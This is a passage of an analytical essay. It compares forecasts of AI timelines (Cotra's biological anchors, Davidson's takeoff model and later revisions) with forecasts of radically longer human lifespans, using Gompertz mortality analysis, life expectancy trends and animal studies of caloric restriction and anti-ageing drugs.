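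Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. In 2020 a V100 chip reached that speed for about $10,000. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that computing per dollar improves by 35% to 60% a year. At those rates the price would fall to $1,000 between 2025 and 2028, so Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a hundred times as much, 10^16 calculations per second, by about 2023. At the same rates, that would happen between 2035 and 2043.

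Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, has held up better than his hardware forecast, since it is close to many current estimates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also used the brain's speed to predict, in about 2000, that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on cheap computers. But a developer can sell the work of one trained model to millions of customers, which justifies a much bigger budget. Crox quotes Epoch AI's estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. With budgets that large, the power of a $1,000 computer no longer determines the date, so Kurzweil's success with 2029 is weak evidence for his figure for the brain.

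### Revisions in 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had improved faster than she expected. None of these reasons involves a new measurement of the brain. She didn't move the date further because she thought AI might be regulated and its abilities would be difficult to turn into economic effects.

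In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a model that included a factor Cotra had left out, the help that AI would give to AI research before it could do everything a person can. In the model, AI that automates some research tasks speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, which brings the next tasks within reach sooner. Davidson's central estimate was that developers need 100 times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000 times more to reach 100%. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the result as about three years from 20% to 100% automation, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

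In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The online version of Davidson's model gives about 2040 with its original settings. Davidson still used Cotra's method to set the final requirement, at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* called the missing feedback the main reason Cotra's date was too late, and it does account for ten years in Davidson's model. But Alexander points out that the feedback had barely begun by early 2026, so it cannot explain why effective compute had already grown much faster than either forecaster expected.

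### Expected and observed growth

The table gives each input's yearly growth factor. Cotra's figures are calculated from her doubling times for the period after 2025, and Davidson's from the settings that Crox lists. The last column combines the slightly different figures that Crox and Alexander take from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra | Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5–2.6 |
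| Computing per dollar | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | 1.35–1.6 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Part of the next row |
| Computing used in training | 1.9 | About 2 | 3.6–5 |
| Better algorithms | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3–2.6 | 2.5 | 10.7–12 |

Alexander writes that effective compute was expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and actually grew by a factor of 10.7. However, 3.6 is also his figure for the observed growth in computing alone, and the forecasters' own inputs give about 2.5, so the error was larger than he suggests. Crox describes progress as about five times faster than Davidson assumed, which is the ratio of the observed yearly growth factor, 12, to the assumed one, 2.5. But the waiting time depends on doublings per year, and by that measure progress was 2.7 times as fast.

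Cotra's short-term forecast of spending did better. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which is within a factor of three of the estimate for GPT-4.5. After that, she expected spending to grow much more slowly. Crox also expects some slowdown, because at the present pace the data centres for one developer's best models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030.

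Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model and also lowered the amount of compute required for full automation. He estimated that the best systems of 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's figures imply that going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 200,000 times more compute, or 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's own requirement.

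| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

With Epoch AI's numbers alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034, not 2030 as Alexander writes. The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios that Crox worked out separately, all of which also use a lower requirement. In Crox's rerun, lowering the requirement moved the date more than correcting the growth rates did, so the growth rates were not Davidson's only important error.

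The requirement of 2 × 10^32 is uncertain. Crox says the share of research that AI could automate is hard to measure, and he considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In his fastest scenario, AI could automate all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened, and in his slowest, by about 2036.

### Why the figure for algorithms was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 study, described by Alexander, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the computing needed had halved about every 16 months.

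Other evidence pointed to similar rates. On fixed hardware, the time that commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano's summary of an older study of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate for transformative AI, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a well-defined image test but could not yet test improvements on a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her arguments were reasonable but moved the estimate in the wrong direction, because a threefold gain each year halves the requirement about every seven and a half months.

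Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less computation. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain.

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor gave a date of about 2045, assuming the requirement halved every three years. Using the image study's unadjusted halving time of 16 months would have given 2039, and using the observed threefold gain would have given 2032. Also correcting spending and hardware prices from 2025 onwards would have given 2030. These dates support Alexander's view that the algorithm figure caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast, though it was not the largest problem in Davidson's.

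The observed rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* concerns how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. A commenter there thinks three times a year is too low, but calculations based on benchmark scores, some of which imply 16 to 26 times, are too high. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites research in which five well-known improvements to language models produced a combined gain of less than 1.5 times.

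Estimates differ partly because people count different things. Epoch AI's threefold estimate does not separate better algorithms from better training data, and some improvements help one model but don't carry over to the next. Crox's slowest scenario therefore assumes a rate of only 1.5 times a year. If that were right, Cotra's figure would have been only slightly too low.

### Critics who noticed the weak inputs

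The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If computing gets cheap enough, developers can afford even the amount that the evolution anchor requires. Nostalgebraist added that the algorithm forecast came from one paper about image recognition, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

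Alexander rejects Nostalgebraist's main argument, because AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law ends. But he credits Nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model could depend on one or two hastily chosen numbers. The algorithm forecast, a secondary example in the critique, turned out to be the most important one.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) replaced the model inputs he disagreed with. The table compares some of his best guesses with Cotra's.

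| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Machine's computing speed compared with the brain's | 10 times | About a third |
| Combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median date | About 2052 | About 2036 |

Hobbhahn's rate of algorithmic progress was closer to the later estimate, but it still implies a gain of only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year. He also changed the biological premise because he thought evolution had made human brains larger than they would need to be if people could learn from as much data as machines do. This change cut the machine's assumed size about thirtyfold, and no later evidence shows whether he was right.

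He also objected that each version of Cotra's model fixed the rates at which algorithms improved and hardware prices fell, and therefore how quickly developers approached the training requirement. She used probability distributions for the requirement itself, which together cover more than 20 powers of ten, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Hobbhahn concluded that the model was overconfident. If Cotra had allowed for even a modest chance that algorithms would improve threefold a year, she would have given more probability to early dates. Her best guess gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

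Hobbhahn's only correction towards later dates was to assume that hardware prices would fall more slowly. He withdrew it in 2023 because it didn't account for the less precise arithmetic that makes AI chips much faster. By then his median forecast for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier.

### Whether events have tested the brain figures

Alexander defends the anchors by saying that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He says the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days. That medium-horizon calculation gives 2045, or slightly later with the limit on spending, while Cotra's full model gives 2052. A gap of several years is still small given how much the anchors differ.

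*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that mistakes can stay hidden when they cancel out. It gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible only because a small chance of the Second Coming balances a small chance of gifts from aliens. The economist's employer would have good reason to doubt the rest of their work. The example is deliberately extreme, but the criticism is fair, because the evolution anchor could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and Cotra's median would hardly move. Checking the median against events would therefore not reveal the mistake.

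The lifetime anchor has been partly tested. A brain does about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, and GPT-4's training took roughly 3 × 10^25 without producing transformative AI, so Cotra was right to raise the anchor to allow for less efficient learning. Even the raised figure, 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, is now within reach. Crox's estimate for the best systems of 2024 is nearly that high after adjusting for two years of threefold algorithmic gains.

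If effective compute has kept growing at the observed rate, the largest training runs are now at about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. They would reach the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. Crox's requirement for full automation, about 2 × 10^33 in the same terms, lies between those two medians. This makes Cotra's middle anchors look reasonable but doesn't independently confirm them, because Crox took the gap between partial and full automation from Davidson, who based it partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

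It is too early to reject the short-horizon anchor, because training runs have not yet reached its median. Alexander thinks the anchor has already failed, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds, and in early 2026 was approaching tasks that take a day, yet had not reached human level. But those measurements show how long a task AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model in training gets useful feedback. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds and still manage week-long tasks. In 2022, a similar possibility led Cotra to forecast an earlier date.

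The basic comparison between brains and machines has had little further testing. The commenter who defended Cotra's approach under Yudkowsky's post called the written support for it "very small and fragile" and mentioned one eight-page document. The commenter would trust the comparison more if someone repeated it with the technology of 1950 or 2000 and found similar gaps between natural and artificial designs.

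Training compute may also be becoming a less complete measure of AI progress. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander thinks this change is too small to upset a forecast that covers so many powers of ten. A commenter on the reply agrees, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

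### Recent forecasts

The AI Futures Project now estimates the computing requirement without using the brain. It says its original model used tests by the evaluator METR, which measure the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. The forecasters estimated how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace human programmers, and how much effective compute that would take. They kept Cotra's idea of effective compute but dropped her biological anchors. Epoch AI's GATE model, by contrast, used Cotra's method to set its requirement.

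The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025 it published a model that put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group expected less help from AI research assistants. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

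In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. The group felt somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and had better evidence.

Surveys of AI researchers give later dates. In the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for the full automation of work was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also found that rewording a question, even with the same definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is as large as Cotra's 2022 revision.

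## Whether human ageing has slowed

Life expectancy can rise a long way even if people age exactly as fast as before, because medicine can save children or lower the risk of death equally at every age. Yet the main premise behind many forecasts of longer lives is that past gains in life expectancy show that medicine can slow ageing, so the gains can continue or speed up. Amodei relies on this premise when he calls a second doubling of the human lifespan "on trend", as does Kurzweil when he starts from the months of life that people already get back each year. It should be easier to test than the premises of AI forecasts, because demographers have death records that go back centuries, while AI forecasters have only a few decades of data.

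### How much slower ageing would add

The Gompertz law gives the median age at death as

median = ln(1 + b × ln 2 / a) / b

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the values for US men from Flietner and colleagues (a = 5.8 × 10^-5 and b = 0.085), b × ln 2 / a is about 1,016, and the median is 6.92 / 0.085, or 81.5 years.

| Change | Median age at death | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | |
| Half the baseline mortality (a) | 89.6 | 8 years |
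| Half the Gompertz slope (b) | 146.6 | 65 years |

Halving a gives an 80-year-old the risk that a 72-year-old has now, but the risk still doubles every eight years. Halving b stretches the doubling time to 16 years, so an 80-year-old has the risk that a 40-year-old has now. Lowering a alone would match the median lifespan from halving b only after eight halvings, which would prevent more than 99% of deaths at any given age.

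The 65 extra years depend on people ageing more slowly from birth, and people who are already old would gain much less from slower ageing. If b halved only when a man turned 40, his median age at death would be about 108. If it halved when he turned 60, he would gain about 10 years, compared with 7 from halving his risk of death at every later age.

These calculations also change either a or b while holding the other fixed, which seldom happens in real populations. Where a is lower, b tends to be higher. Flietner and colleagues describe this pattern in richer countries, though they add that some recent data no longer show it. In the formula, a 12% rise in b would cancel the benefit of halving a. Some researchers suspect that the link is an artefact of estimating both numbers from the same data, but *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* cites later work in which the artefact made very little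 difference. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, the link makes real differences in the rate of ageing hard to isolate.

### Slower gains in the longest-lived countries

Olshansky and colleagues found that death rates over the age of 65 fell by only about 1.2% a year. They also measured how fast life expectancy rose from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains slowed almost everywhere but sped up in South Korea and Hong Kong, possibly because both places made most of their progress only in the past 25 years.

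Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. That is about 2.7 months per year. The team defined "radical life extension" as a gain of about 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, per calendar year, roughly the pace of the twentieth century.

Under the Gompertz formula, that pace is hard to keep up once few people die young. With b at 0.085, adding one year to the median lifespan requires cutting death rates at every age by about 8%. Adding 0.3 years every year would require cutting them by about 2.5% annually, twice the rate the longest-lived countries achieved among older people.

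The formula implies that each further year of life expectancy requires the same percentage cut in death rates. Olshansky's team thinks the required cut is getting larger. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the pro-longevity website lifespan.io, gives some of the team's figures. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut, which is close to what the formula gives. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, about twice what the formula gives even with the slightly steeper slope typical of women. If the figure for women is right, gains do become harder as people live longer, and a forecast that uses a plain Gompertz curve is too optimistic.

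The team also estimated that, on average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in 2019 will live to 100. Even in Hong Kong, the estimates were only 12.8% for girls and 4.4% for boys.

### Which ages the gains came from

A bad decade can lower or stall period life expectancy without changing how long people eventually live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore uses data from 23 rich countries to forecast cohort life expectancy. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that rate had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

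The team used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths of people born between 1939 and 2000. All six predicted that life expectancy would rise more slowly, by 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% below the earlier pace. None predicted a life expectancy of 100 for any cohort born by 2000.

Forecasts of this kind have often underestimated life expectancy, so the team tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy is already known. Several methods underestimated it. In the leading countries, the typical error was between 13% and 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. With the worst method, past bias could therefore explain most, but not all, of the predicted slowdown. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all extend patterns in past death rates and none can account for a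 new kind of treatment.

The table shows how much each age group contributed to the yearly gain in life expectancy in Switzerland, which is often among the leading countries. In the last column, future death rates are assumed to fall twice as fast as forecast.

| Ages | Born 1900–1938 (years gained per birth year) | Born 1939–2000 | Born 1939–2000, faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
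| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Smaller gains under age 20 account for 70% of the slowdown. That part has already been observed, because everyone in the study has grown up. Gains over age 60 hardly slow, from 0.11 to 0.09 years. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that medicine has hit a biological limit in old age, and Andrade and colleagues say that their results neither support nor refute such a limit. The table is much stronger evidence against extending the old trend, because progress against the diseases of old age only ever supplied a small part of it.

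### The second doubling

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts a second doubling of life expectancy, after a first that raised it from about 40 to 75. In the Swiss figures for people born between 1900 and 1938, 46% of the gain came from children under five and only 21% from people over 60. Another doubling would have to come almost entirely from older people. At 0.11 years per birth year, gains over the age of 60 would add 11 years in a century, and adding the 75 years that Amodei predicts would take nearly 700 years.

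Switzerland is only one country, and other ways of dividing up the gain attribute more of it to old age. *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* attributes about half of the Swiss increase since the 1870s to longer lives and the other half to deaths becoming concentrated at older ages. If half of Amodei's 35-year gain came from longer lives, repeating that half would add about 18 years and bring life expectancy to 93.

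The first doubling also depends on the choice of country. US life expectancy rose by 58%, from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*. The gains from age 65 onwards were slow.

Even if past gains continued at the same rate, regardless of their source, life expectancy would not reach 150 within a century. *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (Economics from the Top Down, 2026) extrapolates from the world average, which rose by about a quarter of a year per year in the twentieth century. At that rate, global life expectancy would reach 91 by 2100 and would not pass 150 until the middle of the twenty-fourth century.

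### Whether the slope has changed

The demographer James Vaupel suggested that everybody's risk of death rises with age at about the same rate, and that people live longer now because the rise starts later. Silvio Patricio tested this idea in *The Rhythm of Aging*, using deaths after age 80 in 12 countries. The Swedish data include people born as early as 1676.

Measuring b is harder than fitting a line to death rates. The frailest people die first, so the survivors are tougher than average, and the death rate of the whole group rises more slowly than the risk of each person in it. Patricio used a version of the Gompertz law that allows for this. Wars and epidemics also affect many birth years at once and can make b drift up or down for decades. He therefore split the changes in b into a steady trend and a series of random shocks whose effects last:

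log b (this birth year) = log b (previous birth year) + trend + shock

He estimated the trend separately for men and women in each country, and none of the 24 trends was statistically distinguishable from zero. The slope averaged about 0.102 for men and 0.107 for women, while the parameter *a* fell over time. Starting at age 50, 60 or 70 led to the same conclusion in the countries with enough data.

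But the test could have missed an important change. To stand out from the shocks, a trend had to be at least 0.76% per birth year in the best data, those for Swedish men, and 2.67% in the worst, those for Italian women. A steady fall of 0.76% per birth year would halve b in about 90 years. Even a fall of 0.1% per birth year, far too small for the test to detect, would lower b by a tenth in a century and add about eight years to the median lifespan. The direction of the estimates is stronger evidence against slower ageing. In 23 of the 24 groups, the best estimate was that b had risen slightly, though these estimates aren't independent because the groups lived through many of the same events.

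Comparisons of several primate populations also suggest that life expectancy can keep improving but that people probably cannot slow the demographic rate of ageing, as Christensen (2023) describes in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*.

The premise is therefore partly right. Death rates at older ages have fallen, so medicine and better living conditions have postponed death in old age as well as in childhood. But there is no good evidence that they have slowed the rise in risk with each year of age, and under the formula, slowing that rise would extend life the most. De Grey's plan could work without lowering b, since repeated repairs might cut death rates as fast as age raises them.

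### The case against a limit

Demographers who predict limits to life expectancy have a poor record. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and Vaupel pointed out that women's life expectancy in whichever country held the record had risen steadily for 160 years, by three months a year. Olshansky's 1990 forecast that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85 has done better than most. The starting points in his team's recent calculations, 88 for women and 82 for men, average 85, so the coming years should test his forecast.

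National averages can also hide continued progress. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) tracked life expectancy in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. The table shows the average annual gain in days.

| Regions | Men, 1992–1999 | Men, 2010–2019 | Women, 1992–1999 | Women, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
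| The record-holder each year | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average of all regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Most of the slowdown happened in regions where life expectancy was already lower. Bonnet and colleagues link it to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. Those ages are far below any biological limit on lifespan, so the national slowdowns are partly a failure to extend the leading regions' gains to other regions.

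The team concludes that longer lives remain possible, and the figures for men support this. For women, gains in life expectancy in the top tenth of regions fell by about a quarter. The record-holding region gained 48 days a year in the 2010s, about half the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found in the record-holding countries. The comparison is imperfect because the regional study leaves out Japan and Hong Kong, but it suggests that life expectancy in the leading places is rising more slowly than it used to.

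People may also be able to live longer without any new treatment. In the lifespan.io article, the ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein estimates that average lifespan could approach 100 if everybody had healthier habits and surroundings. According to the article, by 2014 women among the richest 1% of Americans already lived to 89 on average, and men to 87. If Kaeberlein is right, life expectancy could rise for decades without showing whether anyone can slow ageing.

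Defenders of radical life extension mostly accept the demographic data. De Grey told lifespan.io that Olshansky's team had given solid evidence that lifespans will not rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs. He objected to the title of their paper, which calls radical life extension "implausible" in this century, because he said they gave no reason to think such breakthroughs were unlikely. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, and both men agreed that Austad would win only if somebody found a way to treat ageing.

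They are right that past death rates cannot rule out a new kind of treatment, and Olshansky's team agrees that its limits are not "brick walls". Olshansky supports research on slowing ageing, though 24tv.ua quotes him calling longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography". But only people who expect a break with the past can discount past death rates in this way. Amodei presents his doubling as a continuation of the trend, so he cannot set the trend aside when it implies a much smaller gain.

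### What the slope measures

Demographers usually treat b as the rate of ageing and a as the risk from everything else. Zhang and Gems (2026), in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, tested this by tracking the health of individual worms until they died. They kept four genetic strains at three temperatures, with and without an antibiotic, giving 24 groups of more than 100 worms each. Every two or three days they touched each worm with a platinum wire and counted it as healthy if it crawled away in smooth waves, or decrepit if it moved badly or not at all.

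They then compared pairs of groups in which one lived longer because of a lower temperature, the antibiotic or a mutation. In 21 of the 27 comparisons where b fell significantly, the longer-lived group spent a larger share of life decrepit. If a lower b meant slower ageing, healthy and decrepit life should have lengthened in the same proportion. In 15 of those 21 comparisons, the extra decrepit time went mainly to the worms that lived longest. When the longest-lived worms survive for many more days in poor health, deaths spread over a wider range of ages and the group's death rate rises more gradually. This lowers b even if no worm stays healthy for longer.

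Baseline mortality (a) was a better guide to health than the slope. In the 36 comparisons where healthy life became longer, a fell in 30, while the slope fell in only 16 and rose in 12.

If people are like these worms, the human record is more encouraging, because a should fall and b should stay steady when people stay healthy for longer. The lack of a trend in b would then not show that ageing has resisted medicine. The 65 years from halving b would also be less attractive, since people might be frail for many of them. However, a can also fall in humans because doctors have become better at keeping sick people alive, so a lower a does not prove that ageing has slowed.

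Applying the result to people is a big step, because the worms in each strain were genetically identical, crawling is only one measure of health, and several comparisons did not fit the pattern. Zhang and Gems think the same could be true of other animals and cite some supporting data from flies and mice, but they have not shown it in humans.

*The Strehler-Mildvan mortality correlation arises from changes in the variability of ageing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, added six more groups of worms and compared every possible pair. The longer-lived group spent a smaller share of its life decrepit in 44% of the pairs where it had a lower b and a higher a, but in only 15% of those where it had a lower a and a higher b. A lower slope (b) can therefore accompany a smaller share of life in poor health. Forecasters who promise healthy years need evidence about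 health, because neither Gompertz number is a substitute for it.

### A proposed limit from mutations

Cells accumulate mutations throughout life, and nobody has a practical way to reverse them. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long people would live if medicine cured every other part of ageing.

They began with people who never age and always have the death rate of a Swiss 30-year-old. Half of them would still be alive after 1,759 years. The team then let mutations kill cells that the body does not replace, such as neurons and heart muscle cells. If a fraction μ of the cells dies each year, the share left after t years is

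share of cells left = exp(−μ × t)

where μ is the number of new mutations per cell per year multiplied by the chance that a mutation kills the cell. An organ fails when its share of living cells drops below a threshold, and the person dies when any vital organ fails. Mutations in these irreplaceable cells cut the median lifespan to 156 years. The liver could last for thousands of years because it makes new cells. Combining the organs gave a median of between 146 and 194 years.

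On these figures, Amodei's 150 years is just about possible, but only if medicine removes nearly all the other causes of ageing. The result depends far more on some of the model's assumptions than on others. Using the death rate of a 20-year-old instead would raise the starting figure from 1,759 years to 1,992 but barely change the final answer, because even at a 30-year-old's risk of death, about 94% of people would reach 156 if their organs did not fail.

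The rate of cell death, μ, and the failure threshold matter much more, because the time until an organ fails is ln(1/threshold) / μ. If mutations killed cells half as often as Efimov and colleagues assumed, the organ would last twice as long. If it could work with 40% of its cells instead of 60%, it would last 1.8 times as long. They had to use rough upper and lower bounds for quantities that have not been measured reliably.

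Other assumptions could make the limit too high. The model counts only the cells that mutations kill, so it leaves out the harm that surviving mutant cells do, including cancer. It also treats each organ's decline as separate, although a weak heart can damage the brain.

The model also excludes large-scale cell replacement, which the team considers extravagant. Cell replacement is the first repair on de Grey's list, so the limit applies to his plan only if doctors turn out to be unable to replace neurons and heart muscle. Replacing neurons without losing the memories stored in their connections could be especially difficult. Before anyone uses 194 years as a ceiling, researchers could compare the neuron loss the model predicts with counts from the brains of people who died at different ages. The real loss should be at least as large as the prediction, because other kinds of damage also kill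 neurons. If it were smaller, the model's rate of cell death would be too high and its limit too low.

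## Whether mouse results and biological-age clocks predict longer human lives

Death records show only what past medicine achieved, so anyone forecasting gains from a new kind of treatment needs other evidence that it will work. Most of that evidence comes from mice and from biological-age clocks, which are statistical scores, often based on chemical marks on DNA, meant to measure how far a body has aged. To forecast human lifespans from the mouse results, forecasters must assume that a treatment will lengthen a person's life by about the same percentage as a mouse's. If they use the clocks, they must assume that a treatment that lowers someone's score will make that person live longer.

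### What long-lived animals gain from eating less

De Grey (2005), in *The unfortunate influence of the weather on the rate of ageing*, rejected the first premise for low-calorie diets. He argued that animals evolved to age more slowly when hungry so that they could outlive a famine and breed afterwards. The weather determines how long a famine lasts, so famines are equally long for every species. A bad year is a large part of a mouse's life but a small part of a person's, so people never needed a response that adds decades. De Grey concluded that eating less, or taking a drug that has the same effect, would add at most two or three years to a human life. Other gerontologists often predicted a 20% gain, which would add 16 years to the median lifespan of US men.

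*You don't need a weatherman* (Rae, 2006) contrasts this "weather hypothesis" with the "proportionality principle" behind most research on drugs that imitate the diet. Rhesus monkeys offer a test because they live about 26 years in captivity. The US National Institute on Aging (NIA) began a trial with 121 monkeys in 1987, and the University of Wisconsin began one with 76 in 1989. The two teams later combined their data in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017). The table shows their estimates of median age at death.

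| Group | Normal diet (years) | Restricted diet (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, males | 26.1 | 28.3 |
| Wisconsin, females | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| NIA, males who started young | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| NIA, females who started young or as adults | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| NIA, males who started old | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| NIA, females who started old | 27.2 | 27.9 |

In Wisconsin, the monkeys on the normal diet died at nearly twice the rate of those on the restricted diet. The NIA found no significant difference in survival. Mattison and colleagues point to several differences between the trials, especially in the control monkeys' diets. The Wisconsin controls could eat as much as they liked during the day, and sucrose made up 45% of their carbohydrates. They weighed almost a fifth more than the average for captive monkeys. The NIA gave its controls measured portions of a diet with half as much fat and much less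 sugar, and most of them weighed about the average or less. The Wisconsin trial therefore compared restricted monkeys with overweight ones, while many of the NIA's controls were already eating moderately.

The NIA also started some monkeys on the diet at only a year old, which may have harmed them. Endometriosis, a disease of the womb lining, killed 12 of the 44 NIA females who started young or as adults, compared with 2 of 30 females in Wisconsin. This makes it hard to tell how the diet affected the NIA females.

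The joint analysis found that eating less in adulthood or old age went with longer survival, but that eating less than the NIA's controls brought no further benefit. Part of its evidence is that the NIA's old-onset monkeys outlived the Wisconsin controls. This comparison is weak because the old-onset monkeys had to reach at least age 16 to join the trial. The evidence on health is more consistent. Age-related conditions appeared 2.7 times as often in controls as in restricted monkeys at Wisconsin, and 2.1 times as often among the NIA monkeys that started young.

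These results do not show how gains grow with a species' lifespan. The male monkeys in the Wisconsin study gained 2.2 years, which fits de Grey's limit, but the females gained 5.8. Both gains may come largely from avoiding obesity, so a person who already eats moderately might gain less than either figure.

### Testing drugs in three laboratories at once

The NIA's Interventions Testing Program (ITP) is the most rigorous source of evidence on drugs. Each year it invites researchers to propose compounds, and reviewers choose the most promising. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas then test each compound simultaneously in genetically varied mice, using the same procedures. In a typical test, about 140 mice of each sex receive the drug and are compared with about 280 untreated ones.

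*Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 of the first 60 compounds the programme tested lengthened life in at least one sex. Eight of the 14 worked only in males. The three new successes named in the title also worked only in males, and raised median male lifespan by 5% to 9%. Some of the successes are probably due to chance, because the programme does not adjust its significance tests for the number of compounds. Testing 60 useless compounds in both sexes would produce about three apparent successes.

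Later tests support that suspicion. In *Astaxanthin, meclizine, mitoglitazone... do not increase lifespan in UM-HET3 mice*, Korstanje, Strong and colleagues (2026) report that none of eleven compounds lengthened the mice's lives. Astaxanthin, meclizine and mitoglitazone had all worked in earlier ITP tests but failed at other doses or starting ages. The earlier results could still be right for the original doses, but a forecaster applying them to people also has to choose a dose and an age.

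Several widely promoted compounds have also failed:

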